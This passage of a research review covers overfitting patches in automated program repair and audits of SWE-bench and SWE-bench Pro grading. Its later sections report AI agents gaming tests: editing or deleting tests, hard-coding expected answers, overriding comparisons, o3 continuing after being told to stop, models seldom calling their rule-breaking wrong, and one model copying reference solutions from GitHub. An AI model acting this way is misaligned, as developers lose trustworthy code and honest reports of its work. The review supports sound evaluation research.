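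Finally, a language model may have seen the developers' fix during training. Nafis studied an archive of patches from 14 language-model configurations, including RepairLLaMA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of the 1,544 patches labelled correct, 1,305 matched the developers' fix. The models may have memorised some of these fixes, which would lower the overfitting share on Defects4J but not on new bugs. We cannot tell from this count how many were memorised, because a short fix is easy to rediscover and a patch that matches the developers' fix is also the easiest to label correct.

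The labels therefore support the claim that RepairLLaMA's patches overfit less often than those of the ten older tools on this benchmark, but they do not show how much of the difference comes from a better generator. RepairLLaMA is also a single system built on a model that is small by 2026 standards, so its result is weak evidence about current agents.

Wu and colleagues decline to pool rates from different studies, and give an example of why. Generated tests flagged 51 of 189 patches (27%) in a 2019 study by Le and others, and 274 of 381 (72%) in the study by Ye and colleagues. These rates can't be used to tell which method is better at finding wrong patches, because the 189 patches included correct ones, which no test should flag, while all 381 were already labeled "overfitting". An average of the two would not describe any population of patches. Averaging RepairLLaMA's share with TBar's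 would have the same problem, because one counts all distinct patches and the other counts one patch per bug.

### Tools tuned to a benchmark

In 2019, Durieux and Martinez found that 22 of 24 Java repair tools had been evaluated on the Defects4J bug collection, but only about half on any other. They then ran 11 tools on 2,141 bugs from five collections, including Defects4J. The 23,551 repair attempts, of up to two hours each, took 314 days of computing time.

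| Collection | Bugs | Bugs with a plausible patch from any tool | Attempts that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 47% | 21% |
| QuixBugs (short algorithms) | 40 | 30% | 4% |
| IntroClassJava (student programs) | 297 | 21% | 1% |
| Bugs.jar (eight Apache projects) | 1,158 | 15% | 65% |
| Bears (72 GitHub projects) | 251 | 10% | 53% |

All 11 tools did significantly better on Defects4J than on the other collections combined. ARJA, for example, patched 21% of the bugs in Defects4J but 4% in Bears and 1% in Bugs.jar. Durieux and Martinez concluded that the tools "overfit Defects4J".

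They offer three possible explanations. Developers may have debugged their tools on Defects4J until they ran smoothly there. Defects4J may contain more bugs of the kinds that these tools can repair. Or removing unrelated changes may have made the bugs easier to repair. For one Closure bug, the cleaned-up faulty version already includes a new helper function, `isNegativeZero`, that contains part of the fix's logic.

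Durieux and Martinez find the first explanation the most plausible, and the error rates partly support it. But errors cannot explain the whole gap. Among attempts that did not end in an error, the tools produced a patch in 16% on Defects4J and in only 4 to 7% on each of the other collections. The two collections of small programs had hardly any errors, yet the tools patched a smaller proportion of their bugs than of those in Defects4J.

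Tuning a tool to a benchmark is a different problem from a patch overfitting its tests. A tool could work only on Defects4J yet produce only correct patches there, or it could patch the same proportion of bugs in every collection and get every patch wrong. Durieux and Martinez counted plausible patches without judging whether they were correct, so their experiment measures only benchmark tuning. These tools do not learn from a training set, so the tuning came from their developers and not from contamination.

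The result still limits what we can conclude from the Defects4J counts. If tools patch fewer bugs outside Defects4J, they probably produce fewer correct patches there too. The share of patches that overfit could rise or fall, depending on whether the number of correct or overfitting patches falls by a larger proportion.

### How many patches a developer has to read

Petke and colleagues argue that overfitting may be a smaller practical problem than researchers believe. When they ran their ten tools on Defects4J, a tool produced a median of 2 plausible patches per bug. A developer who reads both will usually either find a correct patch or learn that the tool has none, and will waste little time even if most patches are wrong.

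Some patch lists are much longer than the median. According to Williams and colleagues, 155 bugs had at least one patch after three hours, and the mean number of distinct patches per tool and bug was 6.71. One combination of tool and bug in their own dataset has 61 patches. Running several tools also means more patches to read. The dataset has 819 patches from ten tools for 92 bugs, or about nine per bug.

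Petke and colleagues propose random selection as the standard that any automatic filter should beat. If a bug has N plausible patches, K of them correct, and a developer reads n chosen at random, then

P(at least one correct patch) = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n patches from N. With two patches, one of them correct, reading both is certain to find it. With nine patches, one of them correct, reading two finds it only 22% of the time.

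The argument also holds only if the developer can recognise a wrong patch. Martinez and colleagues needed more than ten full days to assess 84 patches, and rated 21 of them hard to judge or beyond their expertise. A maintainer who knows the code would be faster, but a wrong patch that passes every test can look convincing. When a system applies its first plausible patch without review, the number of patches per bug matters less, and the risk depends on how often that first patch overfits. This share was between 63% and 97% for all but one of the tools that Liu and colleagues tested.

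### Rankings when labels are missing

Researchers rarely have time to review every plausible patch, and many papers count the unreviewed ones as wrong. Nafis examines whether the winner of a comparison would change if those patches had different labels. For two techniques that each choose one patch per bug, the method computes the smallest and largest possible difference between their success rates over every possible labeling of the unreviewed patches. The comparison is "decided" if the whole range lies on one side of zero, and "open" otherwise.

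Suppose techniques A and B are compared on four bugs. On the first, A's patch is correct and B's is wrong. On the second, they choose the same patch. On the third, A's patch is unreviewed and B's is wrong, and on the fourth, A's is wrong and B's is unreviewed. Let a and b be 1 if the unreviewed patches of A and B are correct, and 0 if they are not. Then

success rate of A − success rate of B = (1 + a − b) / 4

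The difference is between 0 and 50 percentage points, so it is unclear whether A did better. Counting both unreviewed patches as wrong would have given A a lead of 25 points.

Nafis applied this to the archive of the 14 language-model configurations, which contains 55,466 distinct candidates for 488 Defects4J bugs. Nafis trained a selector on the archive and compared it with 16 simpler methods of choosing among these candidates. Only 3.9% of the candidates had no label, but this left four of the 16 comparisons undecided, all with the methods that performed closest to the selector. Counting unlabelled patches as wrong would have put the selector ahead in three of those four, by 1.0 to 3.1 points, although the labels did not support any of those wins.

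Further tests and reviews decided all 16 comparisons in the selector's favour. Any of the original 12 would become undecided again only if at least 29 labels were wrong. For the four decided later, two to nine wrong labels would be enough, depending on the comparison.

More testing cannot settle every comparison, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is correct. If two techniques would tie when every unlabelled patch is counted as wrong, each new failure brings the result closer to a tie. Nafis ran 34.7 hours of tests on one such comparison without settling it. Re-running copies of the developers' fixes that the archive had wrongly recorded as failures settled it in 0.8 hours.

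The results were much less certain on seven other sets of patches, where the final evidence was enough to decide only 20 of 106 comparisons. On two of these sets, the selector that had won every comparison on Defects4J lost to simply choosing the patch that the models had generated most often. The selector had learned in training which model configurations were reliable on Defects4J, and that knowledge did not carry over.

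Comparisons between repair models held up better in the RepairLLaMA paper, the only one Nafis checked. Of its 23 published comparisons, 22 kept the same winner whatever the unknown labels were. The overfitting share is much less certain. In the archive of 14 configurations, 1,544 patches are labelled correct, reviewers rejected 1,302, and 2,171 have no label. Leaving out the unlabelled patches gives an overfitting share of 46%. The true share could be anywhere from 26% to 69%, depending on how many of the unlabelled patches pass the tests and how many are correct.

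The existing labels can also be wrong in ways that favour one model. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and these copies should pass the tests. On 51 bugs for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Most of GPT-4's failures were recorded as compilation errors. Nafis re-ran 80 failed copies from the archive, and 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. Comparing the models on the recorded test results would therefore have understated how many bugs GPT-4 repaired correctly.

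## SWE-bench results re-judged with additional tests

An agent tested on SWE-bench starts with a written issue, whereas a tool tested on Defects4J starts with a failing test. The agent never sees the tests that will grade its patch, so it can't fit the patch to them, but a wrong patch can still pass. Several groups have therefore rechecked patches that SWE-bench counted as successes, using the rest of the developers' tests, newly generated tests or manual review. Here, a plausible patch is one that passes SWE-bench's own tests, and the extra tests act as withheld tests.

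### How an issue becomes a task

SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including Django and the mathematics library SymPy. Each task comes from a GitHub pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposed and the project merged to resolve an issue. The changes to the program become the reference patch, and the changes to the test files become the hidden tests. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix.

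To grade an agent's patch, the benchmark applies it together with the new tests and runs only the test files that the pull request changed. At least one test in these files failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Others may have passed both before and after, and these check for regressions. The patch succeeds only if all tests of both kinds pass.

Wu and colleagues point out that a test which fails before the fix and passes after it distinguishes two versions of the program, whereas an agent's patch creates a third. The developer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix and had little reason to think about other ways of resolving the issue, so the tests may accept an incorrect alternative or reject a correct one.

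Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from Django. (This is a different Yu from the one behind UnsatGuided.) The issue asked Django to start the PostgreSQL command-line client through Python's `subprocess.run` and to pass the database password in an environment variable. Python accepts only strings as environment variables, so the developers converted the password. In simplified form:

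```
# reference patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# patch by several agents
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The hidden test uses the password `'secret'`, which is already a string, so both versions pass. If the password in the settings is the number 123456, the agents' version fails. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that left out the conversion to a string, passed the original test and failed a new test with a non-string password. But their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so one could argue that the new test requires something the agents were never told.

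Most audits use SWE-bench Verified, a subset that OpenAI released in 2024. Three experienced engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) lists the problems that prompted this screening: tests that were too specific, vague issue statements, and environments in which tests failed for unrelated reasons. These problems all make correct patches fail, and the list does not include weak tests, which let wrong patches pass.

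### Running the developers' other tests

The earliest of these audits, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan and colleagues, 2024), classified accepted patches by hand. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found some patches passed because the issue text already contained the solution, and others because the tests were too weak. *SWE-Bench+* covered a single agent and used the full SWE-bench, which includes the low-quality tasks that SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove.

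Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They took the 877 patches that had passed and ran every test file in each repository, ignoring unreliable tests and tests of coding style. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passed. In one Django task, for example, the agent had rewritten how session data is encoded in an older format, and the existing decoder could no longer read the result. The decoder's test was in a file that the pull request hadn't changed.

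Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool, to look for faults that no developer had tested for. It selects up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly and that depend on the patched code. It then shows a language model both the agent's patch and the reference patch, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

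| | CodeStory | Learn-by-interact | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an accepted patch, of 500 | 311 | 301 | 265 |
| Patches failing the full developer suite | 26 (8.4%) | 23 (7.6%) | 19 (7.2%) |
| Patches behaving differently from the reference | 91 (29.3%) | 97 (32.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches. Most of these, 215, had passed the full developer suite. A difference doesn't make a patch wrong, so Wang and colleagues compared each patch in a sample of 77 with the issue, the tests and the reference. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

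One of the incorrect patches concerned SymPy, which wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The agent disabled the check whenever evaluation was off, which stopped the false error but also let users create points that really did have imaginary coordinates. The undecided cases came mostly from gaps in the issue descriptions. In one, saving a Matplotlib figure to a file crashed because its canvas attribute could not be saved. The agent's patch left the canvas empty when the figure was reloaded, while the developers' patch kept it available. The issue doesn't specify which should happen.

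Wang and colleagues then estimated the number of incorrect patches among all 877. They assumed that the 260 differing patches contained the same proportion of incorrect ones as the sample, and added 23 patches that had failed the developer suite but for which PatchDiff had found no difference:

260 × 22/77 + 23 ≈ 97

Of the 877 patches, 97 (11%) were wrongly counted as successes. The three agents made 1,500 attempts in total, so these 97 patches inflate their average score by about 6.5 percentage points. The paper gives 6.4 points in the body and 6.2 in the abstract.

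This calculation counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the same formula would give about 270 wrong patches, or 31%, and an inflation of 18 points. Wang and colleagues also give a margin of about 9 points either way for their small sample, which puts the 11% between 8% and 14%. The estimate also assumes that a patch is correct if neither method found anything wrong with it. PatchDiff's tests came from GPT-4o mini, a small model even when the study appeared, and a better test writer would probably have found more differences.

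### New tests for all 500 tasks

PatchDiff writes tests for one patch at a time. UTBoost, an earlier tool by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to add tests to the benchmark itself, so they apply to every agent. Yu and colleagues report that it exposed 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. When they ran its tests on a newer collection of 11,041 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified, 105 failed, in 10 of the 500 tasks.

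A benchmark can also accept a wrong patch because of a mistake in the parser, the program that reads test results from a text log. Dan and colleagues report that in SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, the parser for one JavaScript test framework assigned tests to the wrong file and dropped failures, affecting 47 tasks. A patch accepted because of such an error has failed an existing test, so it does not count as overfitting. The same is true of the GenProg patches accepted because of a broken harness. Fixing the parser solves the problem without any new tests.

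SWE-ABS searches more thoroughly for missing tests. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the hidden tests, and writes more tests. It then revises any that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. The tool also traces which lines of code are connected to the patched lines and requests tests for any of them that no test has reached.

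The next stage uses mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch. GPT-5 tries to write mutants that are wrong but pass the benchmark's tests. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy had to recognise "NO" in a data file regardless of case. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and passed because the tests contained only the first two spellings. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. For each wrong mutant that survives, GPT-5 writes a test to catch it. If a mutant that behaves the same as the reference patch fails a test, the model loosens that test.

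Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to the accepted patches of the 30 highest-scoring agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches (19.8%), including at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The average score fell from 73.6% to 59.0%. The top agent, which combined the TRAE system with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

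Most of the effect came from asking GPT-5 for more tests. These initial tests lowered the average score by 10.3 points. Adding tests of unreached lines increased the drop to 11.3 points, and adding tests that targeted the mutants increased it to 14.6. Yu and colleagues attribute UTBoost's much smaller effect to its lack of these two targeted steps, but their initial tests had rejected patches in 190 tasks before either step. The difference must therefore have other causes too, perhaps the language model or the prompts.

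Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. One logic error was in an agent's patch for Django's admin pages, which showed a "Save as new" button based on a user's permission to change records instead of permission to add them. The patch required both permissions. No original test included a user who could add records but not change them.

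The new tests can also be too strict. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of the tasks, the new tests depended on details of the reference patch. One of these tasks came from the testing tool pytest, which crashed when it displayed certain binary values. The developers fixed this with a function that displays such values safely, and they happened to limit its output to 42 characters. A new test enforced this limit, although the issue didn't specify one.

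Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for these 53 tasks before calculating the figures above. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of those accepted. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that is a share of tasks and doesn't show how many correct patches the tests rejected. Apart from the 100 patches they read, they count a patch as wrong because it failed a new test. The real overfitting share could be lower than 19.8% if some of the remaining tests are too strict, as the password test arguably is. It could be higher because the new tests don't cover every input either.

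### Whether higher-scoring agents overfit less

SWE-ABS reports every agent's score before and after adding the new tests. Each agent submits one patch per task, so dividing the drop in score by the original score gives the share of its accepted patches that the new tests reject. For the top five agents, in order of original score, this share is 21%, 16%, 20%, 17% and 19%.

The share ranges from 14% to 26% across all 30 agents. It averages 18.5% for the ten highest scorers, 19.8% for the next ten and 21.2% for the last ten. Higher-scoring agents had slightly smaller shares, but the correlation is weak (about −0.29) and could easily arise by chance with 30 agents. The scores also cover a narrow range, from 70.4% to 78.8%.

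The appendix to *SWE-ABS* covers a wider range, with results for 29 language models whose original scores run from 8.0% to 74.4%. All of them used mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold (software that lets a model read files and run commands).

| Original score | Models | Average share of accepted patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 4 | 22% |
| 60% to 69% | 9 | 27% |
| 53% to just under 60% | 7 | 26% |
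| Below 35% | 9 | 28% |

The correlation is about −0.35, also too weak to rule out chance with 29 models. The four best models have the lowest average share, but among the rest the share hardly changes with the score. The results for the weakest models are imprecise because they had few accepted patches. Llama 4 Scout had 40, and the new tests rejected 12 of them.

With the stronger model, the number of wrong patches rises much more clearly than their share falls. The new tests rejected 32 of GPT-4o's 116 accepted patches (28%) and 82 of Claude 4.5 Opus's 372 (22%). Claude 4.5 Opus therefore had more than three times as many patches that passed the new tests (290 compared with 84), but also 50 more that failed them.

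Under the probability model, the relation may be this flat because a better model overfits less on any given task but also gets patches accepted on harder tasks, where more of them are wrong. Separating these effects would require comparing strong and weak models on the same tasks, which the totals in the appendix don't allow.

The share of accepted patches that the new tests rejected seems to depend on the scaffold at least as much as on the score. The tests rejected 25% of the accepted patches that GPT-5 wrote with mini-SWE-agent and 15% of those it wrote with OpenHands. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, they rejected 23% with mini-SWE-agent and 14% with Sonar's agent. In both pairs, the scaffold with the higher score had the smaller share of rejected patches, though the settings may have differed in other ways.

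Other audits don't show a clear advantage for stronger agents either. Wang and colleagues examined three agents and found that the higher scorers had a slightly larger share of patches that failed the full developer suite, though the differences amounted to only a few patches. Ma and colleagues used formal specifications to find counterexamples to about a quarter of the accepted patches from the newer Claude Opus 4.8, but these specifications are a stricter standard than a set of new tests, so the figure isn't directly comparable.

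### Tests that reject correct patches

As scores on Verified levelled off, OpenAI investigated why models still failed some tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of these tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention, and 5.1% had other flaws.

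A task from the Python code checker pylint shows the first kind of flaw. The issue is a request for type hints to appear in diagrams, but the test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers added in their fix. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, the test file fails before any test runs. A SymPy task shows the second kind. The pull request fixed three issues with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the agent receives the text of only one.

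OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to tasks that were already causing trouble, and comes to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated the problem across the whole benchmark by having two language models read the issue and tests for every task and judge whether some reasonable, correct fix would fail. On tasks that human reviewers had already assessed, the pair of models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. They flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%).

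In one flagged task, a Django date field crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test requires the fixed code to return the text "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify what to return. A patch that returned the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

The top 30 agents solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might also be harder, so that gap alone doesn't show that the agents' failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a language model loosen the strict requirements, and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. The original faulty program still had to fail the loosened tests, and the reference patch had to pass them. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

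Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test checked. Some of the 61% are probably wrong for the same reason, and Aggarwal and Hu treat their result as an upper limit. If every patch that passed the loosened tests were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45.

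Weak tests therefore inflate scores, while overly strict tests lower them. The new tests in SWE-ABS removed an average of 73 successes per agent, and looser tests would restore up to about 45. Together, these changes would lower the average score from about 74% to roughly 68%. This estimate is rough because nobody has run the SWE-ABS tests on the patches that looser tests would admit. If weak tests inflate scores by only about 6 points, the lower estimate from Wang and colleagues, the two errors could nearly cancel. Even then, the benchmark would have misjudged many individual patches.

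Overly strict tests also make it harder to separate ability from memory. If a test requires a detail that the issue doesn't give, an agent may pass because the fix was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a Django parameter named `edit_only`. Its reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

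OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination by having GPT-5 question each one over up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

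Contamination could also explain some of the small advantage that the four best models on mini-SWE-agent have under the new tests, if they had memorised more fixes than the weaker models.

### SWE-bench Pro and its revision

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The required changes are larger than in SWE-bench Verified. People have also supplemented each issue with a list of requirements and a description of any new functions. At the end of 2025, the best agent scored 45.9%, compared with 78.8% on Verified.

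The tests for Pro's harder tasks were no better than Verified's. Yu and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to 150 Pro tasks, chosen at random from those that at least one of 13 agents had solved. The new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 97 of these tasks (65%), compared with 50% of the tasks in Verified. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on Pro and 14.6 points on Verified. The two drops are not directly comparable, because the Pro sample excluded tasks that no agent had solved, and including them would make the drop on Pro smaller.

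OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdrew the company's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and engineers then examined. The agent review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34%). The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

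Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the Pro tasks for overly strict tests. They could not measure how often their judges wrongly flagged a Pro task, because they had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound. At worst, a test can require faulty behavior. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a test in a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. An operator called "is not one of" should return true when a value is missing from a list, but the test passes only if it returns false, apparently because the benchmark copied the test before the developers noticed their mistake. To pass, an agent has to violate the task's requirements and reproduce the mistake.

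In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised version, SWE-Bench Pro V2. Language-model agents and 23 engineers reviewed the original 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. The table shows the main defect in each of the 480 repaired or discarded tasks.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
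| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Where the tests required something unstated, the engineers usually added it to the instructions and left the tests alone. In one task, an agent had to find a Mac application's name when the system couldn't read it. The test expected "Sample", but the instructions didn't mention removing the ".app" ending, and agents returned "Sample.app". Every attempt before the repair failed. Afterward, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved the task. For each repair made during the main review, a second engineer who had not seen the original task wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the repair was accepted only if that solution passed.

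The revision also removed a way to look up answers. During the review, one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. In V2, an agent can connect only to its own language model while it works.

On the revised tasks, 11 combinations of model and scaffold scored between 87.2% and 99.4%, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest. Dan and colleagues conclude that the strongest systems fail fewer than 1% of tasks when the grading is correct. The revisions show that many earlier failures were caused by errors in the benchmark, but they are much weaker evidence that the passing patches are correct.

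The engineers discarded 33 weakly tested tasks instead of writing new tests for them, and added a single check to one more. In one discarded flipt task, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so an agent could pass with a cache that never stored anything. Dan and colleagues' reviewers found weak tests to be the main defect in only 34 of 731 tasks (5%), while SWE-ABS rejected accepted patches in 65% of its sample. The two figures measure different things, because the reviewers mostly looked for changed behaviour that no test exercised, while SWE-ABS counts a task if any of the 13 agents' patches fails any new test, including a test that may itself be too strict. Reviewers can also easily miss a gap as small as a missing test for the spelling "No" or a numeric password.

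Before release, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference patch passes on all 642 tasks and an empty patch fails on all of them. SWE-bench's original tests already distinguished these two versions of the program. The 99.4% is therefore the share of tasks with a plausible patch, and the share of overfitting patches on V2 remains unmeasured.

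## Language-model agents that special-case or alter the tests they can see

SWE-bench hides its grading tests, but an agent in everyday use usually works in the developer's copy of a repository. There it can read the tests, run them and often edit them, so it can pass them without repairing the fault. It can special-case the tested inputs by writing their expected answers into the program, or it can weaken, skip or delete a test. It can also change how the program compares values, so that a wrong result counts as equal to the expected one.

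GenProg and its successors passed tests mostly by deleting code, and a wrong patch was accepted only if it happened to pass the tests. A language model can read a test and write code specifically to pass it, which makes wrong patches more likely to be accepted.

A developer who accepts a patch because it passes a test the agent edited has accepted an overfitting patch. The patch fails if the developer restores the original test before running it, but restoring tests does not expose special-casing, because that shortcut is in the program.

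### Misunderstandings and deliberate workarounds

An agent may write a narrow patch because it has misdiagnosed the fault. But some agents state in their reasoning that a test is wrong, or that a proper fix cannot pass it, and then make it pass anyway. A clearer bug report might help an agent that has misdiagnosed the fault, but these agents have already identified the problem with the test.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents tests that contradict the written task. In one Django task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 first implemented the feature correctly, noted the contradiction and submitted its work without changing the test, as instructed. After five failed attempts, it replaced the error code with an object that compares equal to any string.

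In another *ImpossibleBench* transcript, OpenAI's o3 noted that a test contradicted itself and that it had been instructed to stop in such cases. It then wrote in its reasoning "I can't just stop" and made the program change its behaviour partway through the test. In another, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty check in a test file it had been told not to modify, and reported the change in its final summary.

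A developer who read that summary would at least know about the change, but agents do not always report what they did. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied rule-breaking in cybersecurity tasks. When asked afterwards, models described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time. Some had considered whether an action would be cheating and then taken it, but often their written reasoning did not discuss the question, so a lack of incriminating reasoning is weak evidence of an honest mistake.

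Some cases remain unclear even with the reasoning available. One Django task asked for new names to replace two outdated database settings, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 first gave priority to the new name, then reversed the order after the test failed, citing compatibility with older code. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this explanation was an excuse or a misreading of the task.

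Experiments can help distinguish between the explanations. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game a task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. If the model were simply confused about the task, its behavior would be unlikely to vary with who was checking the work.

### How ImpossibleBench works

Zhong and colleagues used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. The first changed one expected value, which for the `absolute` function would mean requiring `absolute(-3)` to return 4. The second kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so `absolute(-3)` would have to return both 3 and 4.

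The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. They were instructed to put the written task first, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that followed these instructions would pass none of the tasks. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with either the reference patch or the unrepaired program. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

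No correct patch can pass these tests, so the overfitting share is 100% by design. The benchmark instead measures the shortcut rate, the share of tasks on which an agent makes the tests pass when it should have failed or stopped.

On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, the shortcut rate was 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. On those with contradictory tests, it was 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Rates were lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the problems with one changed value.

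The rates for contradictory tests are the firmer evidence, because no ordinary program can satisfy two tests that contradict each other. When a test has one changed value, the reference patch fails it, but the issue may not rule out the new value. Many SWE-bench issues leave details unspecified, so an agent could reasonably take such a detail from the test.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that more capable models generally took the shortcut more often. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models they tested, had the highest rate on the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value. But the pattern did not hold among Anthropic's models, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 had lower rates than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7.

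The models also used different methods. Given contradictory SWE-bench tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited them in more than 79% of their passing attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each accounting for more than 14% of their passes: editing tests, changing comparisons, special-casing, and storing information between calls so that the same input gave different answers. When only one value had changed, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased it.

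### Effects of instructions and access to tests

Several changes to the setup affected the shortcut rate. All the figures in this table are for contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
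| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Repeated submissions with feedback | SWE-bench | average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The loosest instructions on LiveCodeBench told the agent to follow the specification, pass all the tests and leave the test files alone. Removing the request to pass all the tests made little difference, and GPT-5 and o3 still took the shortcut more than 85% of the time. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape its code around that test. They reduced o3's rate to 33% and GPT-5's to 1%. The wording did not significantly change how many problems the models solved on the original benchmark.

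On the SWE-bench tasks, letting agents end the run by reporting an error worked much better than stricter wording. Zhong and colleagues told the agents to submit a fixed phrase if they found an error in the task, and submitting it ended the run immediately. Without that option, an agent that correctly refused to continue got another failure message and another turn. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

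Hiding the tests reduced the shortcut rate almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. This worked well for Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did not stop agents from special-casing tests or changing comparisons.

Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but the shortcut rate on the impossible versions also rose, from 33% to 38%.

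### How rewards for passing tests can teach shortcuts

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, a special-cased patch gets the same score as a real repair. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task.

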